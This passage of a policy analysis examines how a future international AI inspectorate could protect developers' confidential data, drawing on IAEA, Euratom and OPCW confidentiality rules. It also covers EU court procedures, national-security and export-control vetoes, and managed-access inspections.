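An AI equivalent of the effective kilogram would be harder to find. The formula for uranium has lasted because the physics of a bomb does not change, but AI developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations. A limit that seemed strict when states signed an agreement could be generous three years later. Inspection rules for AI would therefore need revising more often than Euratom's, which went unrevised for seven years in the 1970s.

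## How inspectorates protect the data they receive

Once Euratom's reports reach the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, the EU's secrecy rules no longer protect them. A Belgian or German operator then has to rely on the promises in the safeguards agreement and on the agency's rules for its own staff.

### The IAEA's duty of secrecy

The IAEA agreement requires "every precaution" in Article 6 but does not define the phrase or set a security standard, so the article's specific bans matter more. The agency may not publish what it learns under the agreement or communicate it to any state, organisation or person. It may share the information with the Board of Governors and with staff who need it, but only as far as necessary to carry out the agreement. The Board may publish summaries about nuclear material if the states concerned or Euratom agree.

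The exception for the Board is broad because the Board consists of 35 governments. When the agency suspects a country, it sends those governments detailed reports, and news agencies often publish the main findings of its confidential reports on Iran the same day. Reports on an AI developer under suspicion could be shared and leaked in a similar way.

Inspectors also have a personal duty of secrecy. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 1965 safeguards system, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), forbade staff to disclose industrial secrets except to authorised colleagues. Under the agency's staff regulations, the duty continues after an official leaves.

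The Additional Protocol gave the agency much more to protect, including maps of nuclear sites. The Board wanted strict confidentiality rules for the new measures, according to IAEA (1997). In a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the agency acknowledged that some of the measures were sensitive and said it was updating its rules. Article 15 of the protocol, in the EU's published text, requires the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" that covers how it handles confidential information, its staff's terms of employment, and the procedure after an actual or alleged breach. The Board approves the regime and reviews it periodically.

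Article 15 leaves the content of all three parts to the agency. This makes the rules easy to update, which would suit a field where methods of attack change every year. Europe therefore agreed to hand over the information without a treaty guarantee of any particular safeguard. European governments on the Board could object if it weakened the regime, but other members could outvote them.

### Classification at the chemical weapons inspectorate

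The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that its 193 member states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical companies, and its confidentiality rules are much more detailed than those in the IAEA agreement. Many of these rules are in the convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which states can change only by amending the convention.

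The annex requires a classification system. The OPCW (2017) uses three levels, defined by the damage that disclosure would do to the convention, a state or a company. The last column of the table lists AI data that might belong at each level.

| Level | Damage from disclosure | Examples at the OPCW | Comparable AI data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm | General reports on inspections, routine correspondence | Energy use of a data centre |
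| Protected | Substantial | Unpublished information on production processes, inspection reports and plans | Chip counts, total operations in a training run |
| Highly Protected | Serious | Process diagrams, analyses of samples, lists of customers with the quantities they bought | Source code, training method, tests that show how to defeat a model's safeguards |

The state that provides the information chooses its classification level, and the OPCW cannot lower it without that state's written consent. If the state does not set an end date, the classification lasts indefinitely. A company has no say in these decisions and must persuade its government to choose a high enough level.

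This rule would not transfer easily to AI. The annex gives the right to classify to the state "from which the information was obtained and to which the information refers". For a chemical plant, these are the same state. But if the AI Office passed on an American developer's figures for a cluster in Texas, the data would come from the EU and refer to the United States. An AI agreement would have to decide whether the EU or the United States sets the classification level, and whether the other can object.

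A document's classification level determines how people must handle it, not who may read it. Rank gives nobody at the OPCW a right to read confidential information. Each job description specifies the access that the post requires, and the OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see that state's information. The secretariat must also store data, as far as possible, in a form that does not directly identify the plant.

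The OPCW routinely sends each state's declarations about its chemical industry to all the other members so that they can satisfy themselves that it is complying. A state may mark its declaration Highly Protected, but this does not stop the OPCW from sharing it. The IAEA agreement, however, forbids the agency from passing an operator's reports to other states.

Suppose, for illustration, that each person who can read a document has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in a given year. If 20 members of an inspectorate's staff can read it, the risk of a leak is about 2 per cent. If two officials in each of 193 states can also read it, the risk rises to about 33 per cent, because there are then 406 readers. States would have to weigh the added risk against the advantage of not having to take the inspectorate's word for everything, which the OPCW's method gives them. They could compromise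 by circulating the total number of operations in each large training run and keeping the evidence for that figure in the inspectorate.

### Staff who leak

OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it (OPCW, 2015). The annex also forbids them to disclose confidential information after they leave, and sets no end date. An inspector who left in 2020 therefore still has a duty of secrecy in 2026, although the signed agreement has expired.

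Five years would be long enough for many AI secrets, since a training method from 2021 has little commercial value now. The greater danger is probably an inspector who leaves to work for a rival developer. The annex does not forbid this, and former inspectors could use what they remember without handing over a document. An AI inspectorate might need to bar inspectors from working for developers for a year or two after they leave, and would have to pay them enough to accept that.

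The OPCW defines a breach as any unauthorised disclosure, whatever its intention or consequences. Carelessness that creates a clear risk is also an offence, even if nobody sees the information. The Director-General must investigate if there is sufficient indication of a violation or if a member state alleges a breach. During the investigation, the Director-General may suspend a suspect or withdraw their access. If the investigation is not finished after three months, the Director-General should send an interim report to everyone entitled to the full findings except the suspects.

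Penalties for current staff follow the OPCW's ordinary disciplinary rules. Former staff can receive a written censure, be banned from future employment at the OPCW, or lose benefits such as those from its staff savings fund. None of these would deter someone offered a few million euros by a foreign intelligence service or a rival company.

Prosecution would be a stronger deterrent, but OPCW officials have immunity from national courts for their official acts. The Director-General may waive it only for a serious breach, once the investigation has established who was responsible and that the breach caused damage. A member state must then bring the case under its own law. Some states may have no law that covers the offence, and the leaker's own government may have ordered the leak.

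### A commission without cases

The convention also set up the Confidentiality Commission to handle disputes over breaches. Its 20 members serve in a personal capacity and include lawyers, diplomats and technical experts. The OPCW's membership list for 2023 to 2025 includes both a Russian and a Ukrainian.

The commission can hear disputes between a member state and the OPCW, disputes that the member states refer to it collectively, and disputes between two states that both choose to use it. It tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can issue a binding decision only between two states that have agreed to be bound by it. A company cannot bring a case.

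In May 2016, the OPCW reported that nobody had asked its Confidentiality Commission to resolve a dispute since the commission was created in 1997 (OPCW, 2016). The members were still practising on invented disputes eight years later, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024).

The lack of cases before the commission is weak evidence about how often leaks happen. It could mean that the OPCW keeps secrets well, but a company may not know that a rival obtained its process diagram from an inspector, and its government may not want a public quarrel over one company's loss. Governments also have little reason to bring a case, because the commission can hear cases only from governments and can seldom bind them.

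### Confirmed leaks

The clearest case of companies losing secrets through an official body is the cyberattack on the European Medicines Agency, a regional regulator, which the agency announced in December 2020. Pfizer and BioNTech said that intruders had gained access to documents about their Covid-19 vaccine, which the agency was then assessing, and Moderna soon reported the same about its own. In January 2021, the agency confirmed that some of the stolen documents had appeared online, and said that the thieves had first altered some of them in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines.

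An AI inspectorate would have to prepare for altered documents as well as stolen ones. A forged page in a genuine set of training records could make an honest developer appear to have broken an agreement. To prove the forgery, the inspectorate would need a trustworthy record of what it originally received.

The IAEA has confirmed two thefts. In November 2012, hackers published contact details of experts who had worked with the agency. The agency said the details came from an old server, and its head at the time, Yukiya Amano, said he did not think the hackers had obtained sensitive safeguards information. The second was much more serious. In a report to its Board in May 2025, the agency said it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Press reports in 2022, based on Iranian papers that Israel had seized, described officials using agency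 records from about 2004 to prepare cover stories for its inspectors.

Commercial secrecy rules do not address the danger that a state could read an inspectorate's files, learn what the inspectors know and what they have missed, and adjust its answers. A government that read an AI inspectorate's files could declare only the training runs that the inspectors had already found. This would harm all the parties to the agreement, even if no company lost a trade secret.

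In 2019, outsiders published leaked internal OPCW documents about a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma the year before. One was an engineering assessment that questioned the OPCW's account of how two gas cylinders had reached the scene. In February 2020, an investigation ordered by the Director-General, Fernando Arias, concluded that two former inspectors had deliberately breached confidentiality. Their supporters call them whistleblowers who exposed the suppression of evidence. Arias said they had not seen all the evidence and could not accept that it did not support their views.

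Whoever was right about Douma, an inspector who disagrees with an official finding but is bound by secrecy rules can only stay silent or leak. Such disagreements would be common at an AI inspectorate because safety tests are so open to interpretation. Giving inspectors the right to send a written dissent to the member states would let them object lawfully, but more governments would then see the data.

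The European Commission, which holds the AI developers' files in Europe, confirmed two cyberattacks in early 2026. In the first, intruders may have obtained the names and mobile numbers of some Commission staff. In the second, they took data from the cloud service behind its public websites, but the Commission said its internal systems were unaffected. Both attacks came before its AI Office's powers over developers began in August.

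### Failed attempts and accusations

On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence stopped four Russian officers outside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment in their car for breaking into the building's wireless network. A day earlier, the OPCW had confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent used against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. The Dutch government expelled the men and made the case public in October. Russia denied the accusation. The attempted break-in is confirmed, but the Dutch authorities interrupted it, and there is no known loss of data.

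The OPCW also faces physical threats. In December 2021, protesters forced their way into its headquarters and reached the secure area. According to the OPCW (2023), confidential information from member states remained protected. The organisation set aside €810,000 to start reinforcing the building's weakest points.

Iran has for years accused the IAEA of passing information about Iranian scientists and nuclear sites to Israel. These complaints intensified after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency soon afterwards. The agency denies the accusation, which remains unproven.

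An inspectorate can lose access to firm data over accusations that are never proven. This is a reason to log every person who opens a file and let an outside auditor read the log. The inspectorate could then show who had opened a particular document, but not what they repeated in conversation.

None of these incidents is a confirmed leak of a company's trade secrets from the IAEA or the OPCW. That reflects well on both, although an undetected leak would not appear in the record. The incidents show that the most determined intruders are governments, some of which belong to the organisation they attack.

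### Who pays for a leak

A company whose secret leaked through the IAEA would have trouble finding anyone to sue. Article 17 of the IAEA agreement provides for claims between Euratom or a state and the agency over damage from safeguards, to be settled under international law. The company is not a party to the agreement, so it would have to ask its government or Euratom to make the claim, and either could refuse for diplomatic reasons. Even if the claim succeeded, the agreement would not oblige the government or Euratom to pass the money on to the company.

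Article 22 provides for arbitration if the parties cannot settle a dispute over the agreement by negotiation. Euratom and the states choose two arbitrators, the agency chooses two, and those four choose a fifth. Their decision is binding. The arbitrators could rule, for example, on whether the agency had taken "every precaution" before a theft, but a company cannot start the proceedings.

National courts offer little more. Article 10 requires each state to respect the agency's immunities, which protect it from lawsuits unless it waives them. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights accepted such immunity for the European Space Agency in a dispute with two workers, partly because the workers had another way to pursue their claim. In 2013 it accepted the UN's immunity in a case brought by relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica, even though the relatives had no alternative. A company suing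 the agency over a stolen formula would therefore be unlikely to succeed.

The OPCW offers even less redress. Its annex provides that the organisation "shall not be held liable" for breaches of confidentiality by its staff, which appears to bar claims by governments as well as companies. Its policy sets no rules on compensation and leaves the matter to the member states.

The company could sue the person who leaked the secret if the organisation waived that person's immunity, but few officials could pay for the damage. Under ordinary trade secrets law, it could also sue a rival that used the secret, if it could identify the rival and a court had jurisdiction. The EU must compensate companies harmed by unlawful acts of its institutions, as it compensated Stanley Adams. But if a treaty required the Commission to send the data and the Commission did so securely, the transfer would be lawful,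 and the company would probably lose.

A developer would also have to prove where the leak happened. If the AI Office, the inspectorate and the developer all had the same file, each could blame the others. Making each copy slightly different, for instance by changing the order of the rows in a table, could help show whose copy leaked.

The agreement could also let a developer bring its own claim before an arbitral tribunal, with compensation paid from a fund to which the member states contribute. Governments would resist unlimited liability, so the fund would need a ceiling, probably far below the value of a leading model. That ceiling might be enough to compensate for a leak of chip counts or a training total.

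### What this means for model weights

If an inspectorate stored the weights of several developers, a thief could steal them all from one building instead of having to steal from several companies. Some of its member states would want those weights, and some of its employees would be citizens of those states. International organisations also run on small budgets, as the OPCW's €810,000 for repairs illustrates. An AI company can spend many times as much on protecting its models.

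Model weights are a little easier to guard than other secrets because the files are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Copying it at 100 megabits a second would take about 22 hours, which gives a well-run security team time to notice. An inspectorate could also physically limit the speed of every connection out of the room where the weights are stored. But thieves can compress the file or copy it slowly over weeks, and an insider with physical access could remove it on a disk.

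An inspector could memorise the main idea of a training method in an afternoon, and limits on a network connection would not prevent that. Fewer people should therefore have access to training methods than to files too large to memorise.

Nuclear and chemical inspectorates may require only the minimum information they need to do their work. The same rule for an AI inspectorate would keep model weights out of its files. Inspectors who needed to test the real model could do so without taking a copy, as the AI Office's officials can.

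## Who can block or delay a transfer

An inspectorate could wait years for data even if it asked only for a developer's chip count and total training compute. The developer can go to court to stop the transfer, EU governments and the developer's home government can invoke national security, and the regional regulator can leave the request unanswered. All of them could still do this even if the EU amended Article 78 of the AI Act, which does not yet allow transfers to an international body.

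### The developer's right to object

A developer cannot withhold its files from the AI Office on the ground that they are secret, but it can object before the Office gives them to somebody else. The rule comes from a case that the chemicals company AKZO Chemie won in 1986. A small British competitor had complained that AKZO was using low prices to drive it out of a market. The Commission gave the competitor some of AKZO's documents and told AKZO only afterwards. The Court of Justice annulled the decision to release them.

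The European Court of Justice's *Samenwerkende Elektriciteits-Produktiebedrijven (SEP) NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1994) restates the procedure the Commission should have followed. The Commission must hear the firm, decide with reasons whether the document contains business secrets, and notify the firm of its decision. It must then give the firm a chance to go to court before releasing anything.

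The SEP case is closer to an inspectorate's situation, because the recipient would have been a public authority with its own duty of secrecy. SEP, a company formed by the Dutch electricity utilities, had begun buying gas from Norway's Statoil. Its usual supplier, Gasunie, had a near monopoly in the Netherlands. The Dutch state owned half of Gasunie, and the economics minister approved its main sales decisions. In August 1990 the Commission demanded the Statoil contract for a competition inquiry. SEP feared that the Commission would send a copy to the ministry, where officials would use Statoil's terms when deciding what Gasunie should charge.

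The court agreed that this was a real danger. EU law forbade the officials to disclose the contract or use it for another purpose, but it could not make them forget what they had read. The court therefore held that, if SEP objected, the Commission could not send the contract to the ministry without a reasoned decision that SEP could challenge. SEP still lost because it had sued over the demand to give the contract to the Commission, and the court held that complying with this demand did not mean the ministry would receive the contract.

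Both rulings rest on a general principle that firms have a right to protect their business secrets, so the EU courts would very probably apply them to an inspectorate. SEP's fear would be justified there too, because a government that finances its own AI developer might lend an official to the inspectorate for three years, and the official would return home knowing how a rival trained its model.

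Under Article 9(6) of the European Commission's 2026 implementing regulation, the Commission must tell a firm that it intends to disclose information the firm claims is confidential, and the firm has one week to object. The Commission may then adopt a reasoned decision that sets a date for disclosure, at least one week after it notifies the firm. These AKZO steps can take only two weeks if the firm uses its full week to object and the Commission decides on the day it receives the objection. The article sets no deadline for the decision, however, so the Commission could take months.

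Like the rest of Article 9, this procedure covers only proceedings that may lead to a fine. It does not cover transfers abroad, but an agreement could copy its timetable. Firms normally have two months to challenge an EU decision, but a firm with one week before disclosure would have to ask a court for an urgent order, because winning later would not make the information secret again.

### Suspension by the courts

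A lawsuit does not by itself stop the Commission from transferring the data, so the firm must also ask the President of the General Court to suspend the decision. The President can suspend it temporarily before hearing the Commission's side.

According to *Interim Relief and Protection of Confidential Information in EU Cartel Decisions* (Fountoukakos and Puech-Baron, 2016), a firm seeking an interim order must show that its case raises a serious legal question and that it will suffer serious and irreparable harm without the order. The judge also weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the interest in disclosure. Judges used to grant such orders so rarely that lawyers advised clients not to seek them. That changed in November 2012, when the court's President blocked the Commission from publishing fuller versions of a cartel decision against Akzo Nobel and Evonik Degussa.

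Fountoukakos and Puech-Baron represented Pilkington, a British glass maker, in the case that settled the test. The Commission had fined Pilkington €370 million for its part in a car glass cartel. In April 2011 the Commission announced it would publish more of its decision, including customers' names and price details. The court's President suspended publication in March 2013 and held that, as a rule, a firm's case fails at this stage only if the information is obviously not confidential.

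The Commission appealed, warning that firms would now need only to claim confidentiality to block publication until the final judgment (European Court of Justice, *European Commission v Pilkington Group Ltd*, 2013). The Court's Vice-President dismissed the appeal but tightened the test. A breach of the right to secrecy is not in itself irreparable harm, so the firm must show what it would lose. Pilkington met this test because nobody could count the people who would read the information online, or estimate what they would do with it.

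The General Court rejected Pilkington's claim in July 2015 because the information was more than a decade old and no longer important to its business. By then the suspension had lasted 28 months. Evonik Degussa also lost in 2015 and appealed, and the European Court of Justice's *Order of the Vice-President of the Court of 2 March 2016* (2016) granted it another suspension. The court decided the appeal a year later. AGC, another glass maker, failed to win a second suspension because its appeal did not contest the finding that its information was no longer secret.

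An inspectorate could argue that these cases concern publication, whereas it would show the data to a few named people. Pilkington relied on that distinction when it answered the Commission's warning. But limiting access did not prevent a suspension in a case involving Alstom, a French engineering company. The High Court in London, which was hearing a claim for damages, set up a confidentiality ring, an order that lets only named people read the evidence, and then asked the Commission for documents. The General Court's President suspended the transfer anyway because, according to Lexgo's *President of the General Court suspends yet another Commission decision*, the High Court would probably reach its judgment before Alstom's own lawsuit was decided, making that lawsuit pointless.

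The 2012 Alstom order is probably a weak precedent. According to Mondaq's *EU General Court prevents European Commission from sharing confidential information*, it treated the risk to Alstom's right to an effective remedy as enough to show urgency. The Vice-President rejected reasoning of that kind in the Pilkington case. The Court of Justice rejected it again in a 2018 case, which the EU's fundamental rights agency quotes in *CJEU Cases C-65/18 P(R) and C-65/18 P(R)-P / Order*. In the EU General Court's *Nexans France and Nexans v Commission* (2017), a cable maker failed to stop the release of information because it had not shown urgency.

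A developer trying to block the transfer of a training total would therefore have trouble showing irreparable harm. It would have a better chance with a training method, since a single reader could remember it and take it to a rival. The Alstom order would be useful to an inspectorate because the President left the Commission free to send a version without the disputed passages, so the High Court could continue some of its work in the meantime.

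A suspension does little once the documents have left the regulator. In the Postbank case, the Commission told two Dutch utilities in September 1994 that they could use its charges against a group of banks as evidence in a national court. The utilities sent the court a copy the same day. In December the President of the Court of First Instance suspended the Commission's decision, but the utilities still produced the document at the hearing, as that court recounts. The Dutch court chose to ignore the document. An EU court would have even less power over an inspectorate with immunity, so a developer would have to act before the transfer.

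### EU governments

Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a member state to withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. A government could use the article to protect what its intelligence service knows about a data centre, or a national laboratory's test results. But the article limits a state's own duty to supply information, and gives a government no obvious right to stop the Commission from passing on data that a developer gave the AI Office directly.

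The Court of Justice has not let governments alone decide what their security requires. Finland once cited the same rule, then numbered differently, when it refused to pay EU customs duties on imported military equipment or to give the Commission the figures. In 2009 the court held that a state must prove that its security requires such an exception. In 2018 it ruled against Austria for ordering passports and other official documents from one company without inviting bids, finding that Austria could have protected secret information by imposing conditions on the bidders. A government that blocked a transfer to an inspectorate might likewise have to explain why strict handling rules would not be enough.

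The treaty sets no deadline for a state that invokes Article 346. If the Commission suspects abuse, it can go straight to the Court of Justice, which rules in private, but the Finnish case took more than four years.

Governments have a firmer veto over information that carries an EU security classification. The Commission's 2015 security rules require it to obtain written consent from the originator, the body that created the information, before releasing the information to another country or an international organisation. The rule also covers documents that draw on another body's classified material. If the AI Office quoted a Dutch intelligence report in a 40-page assessment of a developer, the Netherlands could block the assessment's release. The rules set no time limit for the originator's reply, and silence does not count as consent.

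The AI Office can avoid most of this by keeping classified material in a separate annex and sending the rest. A developer cannot create an originator veto by marking its own files "confidential", since only public authorities can classify information. The rule is justified because intelligence services would stop sharing their findings if recipients could pass them on freely.

### The developer's home government

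The United States has changed its position on exporting model weights twice in two years. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published the weights. The department would normally have refused licences for countries outside a short list of allies. Austria, where the IAEA has its headquarters, was not on the list.

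The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded it on 19 November 2026. The replacement rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies from China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the precision of its calculations), or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

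American law therefore no longer appears to require a licence for every export of advanced model weights, but the government can still block access by direct order, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Firms and an inspectorate would learn of such an order only when the government issued it, so they could not plan around it as they could a published rule.

The department has also claimed wider powers. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an alert from the American law firm WilmerHale, notes that the department used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export. The department had also pushed for a new law to regulate remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority. A cloud company might challenge the November rule in court, but a developer would have much less reason to challenge an order keeping its weights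 in America, since it would usually want them there too.

American export law also applies to controlled items after they leave the United States. If the AI Office held technical data under American export controls, it might need an American licence to pass them to an inspectorate in another country. Showing the data to a foreign inspector can count as an export to that inspector's home country. These rules could apply to details of how to make advanced chips, which the United States still controls, but would hardly apply to the number of operations in a training run, because nobody could learn how to build anything from that number.

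The time this takes depends on the method. A 1995 executive order gives American agencies 90 days to decide an export licence application or refer it to the president, but time spent waiting for information may not count. A direct order has no time limit.

China has a comparable veto. Its Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. An inspectorate might argue that the law doesn't apply to it because it is neither, but a Chinese developer would be unlikely to rely on that argument against its own government.

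A home government that joins the agreement can give up some of this control in advance, for example by issuing a standing licence for chip counts and training totals. If it does not join, the developer may have to choose between disobeying it and facing penalties in Europe.

### The regional regulator

The AI Office could block a transfer most easily, because Article 78(5) of the AI Act permits it to share data but does not require it to do so or to explain a refusal. It might have legitimate reasons to delay, such as a staff shortage or a wish to keep developers talking to it. It might also want to hide that it had overlooked a violation.

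EU law sets a stricter standard when a national court asks for documents. In *Postbank* the Court of First Instance held that the Commission may refuse only in exceptional circumstances, when no precaution would fully protect other people's rights or the Union's functioning and independence. The Commission must first consider lesser measures, such as marking the secret passages so that the court can protect them. That standard comes from the duty of EU institutions and member states to cooperate, so an agreement would have to explicitly extend it to an inspectorate.

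Partial withholding is harder to deal with than outright refusal, because an inspectorate that receives four documents may not know that there were five. In American lawsuits, courts generally require a party that withholds confidential legal advice to list the withheld documents, with enough detail for the other side to challenge the withholding. An AI agreement could similarly require the regulator to give the date, type and author of each document it held back, and the reason. The list would not expose a regulator that left a document off it, but a false list is riskier to defend than a vague summary.

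### How the IAEA agreement deals with refusal

Under Article 85 of Euratom's 1973 agreement with the IAEA, Euratom has 30 days to say whether it accepts a proposed inspector. The agency may appoint only people whom Euratom and the states have accepted, so no reply has the effect of a refusal. Under the Additional Protocol, an appointment stands unless Euratom rejects the inspector within three months, so Euratom can no longer delay an appointment by failing to answer.

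The agreement also allows Euratom to limit inspectors' access in unusual circumstances. Under Article 76, the two sides must then promptly find another way for the agency to do its job, and the Director General must report each such arrangement to the Board. Under Article 77, the agency needs Euratom's agreement to see places or information beyond its normal access. A disagreement goes to the Board or to arbitration.

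Arbitration could itself be used to delay a transfer. If either side fails to choose its arbitrators within 30 days, the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint them, but the agreement sets no deadline for the ruling. Under Article 18, however, if the Board decides that an action is essential and urgent for verification, it can call on Euratom or a state to take it without delay, even if arbitration has begun.

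A finding under Article 19 that the agency cannot verify non-diversion is also hard to delay. The Board must first give Euratom or the state a reasonable chance to reassure it, but Article 22 excludes the finding from arbitration. The Board does not have to decide whether anyone has cheated or whether a refusal to admit inspectors was justified, since even a justified refusal can prevent verification.

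North Korea's agreement with the IAEA contains equivalent clauses, and the agency used them in 1993. On 9 February it asked to inspect two sites that it suspected held undeclared nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. The Board called on the country to admit the inspectors, then reported the refusal to the UN Security Council on 1 April, 51 days after the request. The clauses let the agency quickly alert the governments that could act, but they could not agree on measures strong enough to open the sites, and the inspectors never got the access they had asked for.

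### Which vetoes to keep

Some vetoes over transfers are worth keeping because a right to object is of little use once model weights have leaked. Governments also have reason to distrust particular inspectors. In 1999 American officials told reporters that their intelligence services had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for spying. Few states with advanced AI developers would probably sign an agreement with no right of refusal, and their participation matters most.

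No single rule suits every veto. A right to reject a named inspector does little to hinder the inspectorate if it can send someone else. Developers could also keep a right to stop model weights from leaving their premises, since inspectors rarely need a copy. A right to block chip counts or training totals would defeat an agreement to limit training, because developers violating the agreement would be the most likely to use it.

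Deadlines would remove much of the delay, particularly if they ran at the same time. Suppose the regulator had 30 days to answer a request, the developer's objection took 28, an EU government had 30 and the home government had 90. One after another, these periods would take 178 days. If they all started together, the longest wait would be 90 days. That could still be longer than a training run, so the agreement should let the inspectorate make its request when the developer declares the run, and require the developer to preserve its records in the meantime.

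Under default release, the data go to the inspectorate if nobody objects in time. This works best for information that would do little harm if leaked. For source code or a training method, a lack of objections could instead lead to an inspection on the developer's premises. Even for training totals, the deadline would have to leave a firm time to ask a court to suspend the transfer, since EU law guarantees the right to an effective remedy.

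The table sets out one possible scheme. The numbers in the last column are illustrations.

| Who can object | How long the delay can last now | What an agreement could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | About two weeks at the speed of Article 9(6); 28 months for Pilkington's suspension | One week to object, a decision within two weeks, and immediate transfer of anything undisputed |
| EU government | No limit | 30 days to object to a specific document and give reasons |
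| Home government | Up to 90 days for an ordinary US licence, sometimes more; no limit for a direct order | A standing licence for compute data; 30 days for anything else |
| Regional regulator | No limit | 30 days, after which the inspectorate may ask the developer directly |

Deadlines and default release would not help against someone who refuses outright, but an agreement can attach consequences to the refusal. The American chip rule of November 2026 does this. A supplier must ask whether a foreign data centre serves Chinese companies. If the data centre will not say, American law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) more mildly calls the refusal a warning sign.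 Either way, the supplier risks its licence position if it ships the chips without resolving the doubt, so the data centre has a commercial reason to answer.

An inspectorate could treat refusal in the same way, reporting each one to the member states and naming whoever refused. A refusal is stronger evidence of a violation when honest developers rarely refuse. Suppose that 5 developers in 100 are breaking the agreement and that 80 per cent of those refuse a request, while 10 per cent of the other 95 refuse for ordinary commercial reasons. Violators then account for 4 refusals and honest developers for 9.5, so only about 30 per cent of refusals come from violators. If the embarrassment of being reported cut the refusal rate among honest developers to 2 per cent and left the rate among violators unchanged, that share would rise to about 68 per cent.

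Violators would also respond to the embarrassment, and some would submit false data instead of refusing, so the inspectorate would need a way to check what it received. It should also distinguish refusals from lawsuits. A developer that asks a court to protect its training method is using a right under EU law, and a report that treated the lawsuit as a sign of guilt would give governments a reason to leave the agreement. The inspectorate could limit its report to saying that it had not yet been able to verify the developer's compliance and naming the court hearing the case.

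## Inspecting sensitive information where it is kept

A developer that will not send its training method to an inspectorate may still agree to show it to an inspector in a locked room. Nuclear inspectors have worked in a similar way for half a century. This avoids creating an extra copy that could be stolen, but it still discloses the secret to the inspector, so the developer and its home government keep some grounds to object.

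### Designs that stay in Europe

Article 8(c) of the IAEA's *Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973) covers plant designs that Euratom regards as particularly sensitive. If Euratom asks, the IAEA must be prepared to examine them on Euratom's premises. Euratom then need not send them to Vienna, as long as they remain "readily available" for the agency to examine again.

The IAEA does not keep a copy of the designs, but it retains the right to examine them again. It needs that right because Article 47 requires it to re-examine designs when operating conditions, safeguards technology or practical experience change. Under Article 48 the agency can also send inspectors to compare a design with the building, so an operator that submitted a false drawing would risk discovery on the first visit.

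Without the Vienna copy, two bodies hold the design instead of three. If each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year falls from about 5.9 per cent to about 4 per cent. But only Euratom can make the request, so a company has to persuade Euratom that its design is sensitive enough. The article also applies only to designs, and Euratom still sends its regular accounting reports to Vienna.

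### Managed access

Buildings need a different rule because inspectors who enter one may see much more than they need to see. Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets while the inspectors get their answer. Article 7 of Euratom's *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1999) lets a state ask for it to protect commercially sensitive information, to meet safety or security requirements, or to stop the spread of knowledge that would help build a weapon. The state and the IAEA then agree on the arrangements, which must not prevent the agency from doing what it needs to give "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

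Only the state, not Euratom or the company, can request limits on access. It can tell the IAEA in advance which places may need them, which is useful because there may be little time to decide what to cover once an inspection is announced. The usual notice is 24 hours, but only two hours' notice is required if the inspectors are already on the site for certain other visits.

The protocol does not list the permitted methods, but the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does so for inspections that one state demands of another. The host may remove papers from desks, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to the presence or absence of banned chemicals. In exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. It may also let the inspectors choose a fixed number of rooms at random, so that it cannot know which ones to clean up. But if the inspectors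 may enter only 10 of a building's 50 rooms, they have an 80 per cent chance of missing something hidden in one room. Logging off the computers would make an AI inspection pointless, since most of the evidence is on them.

### The centrifuge halls

Most of the hard bargaining over what inspectors may see has concerned uranium enrichment. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards, leaving the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235, the kind that fuels reactors and bombs. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect many into cascades. A plant that makes reactor fuel enriched to 5 per cent could make weapons material with the same machines if the operator rearranged the pipes. Inspectors therefore want to check how the pipes are arranged, but owners want to keep the machines hidden from visitors.

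The owners' secrecy also protects the public. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan and later supplied the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

The operator of Urenco's plant in Almelo, in the Netherlands, refused inspectors' request to enter, according to an IAEA negotiator interviewed in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series from the American government laboratory PNNL. He recalled that the inspectors could stay outside, but from there they could not assure anyone that the plant was not diverting uranium or enriching it too far.

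Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, writes that disputes of this kind delayed a standard approach for more than a decade. The project's six states were Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany, and Euratom and the IAEA also took part. Walker draws on government papers released since, which show that the three Urenco countries could hardly agree among themselves. By late 1981 the British and the West Germans feared that the Dutch would settle terms for Almelo without them. Walker nevertheless thinks the joint result was better than a separate Dutch deal would have been.

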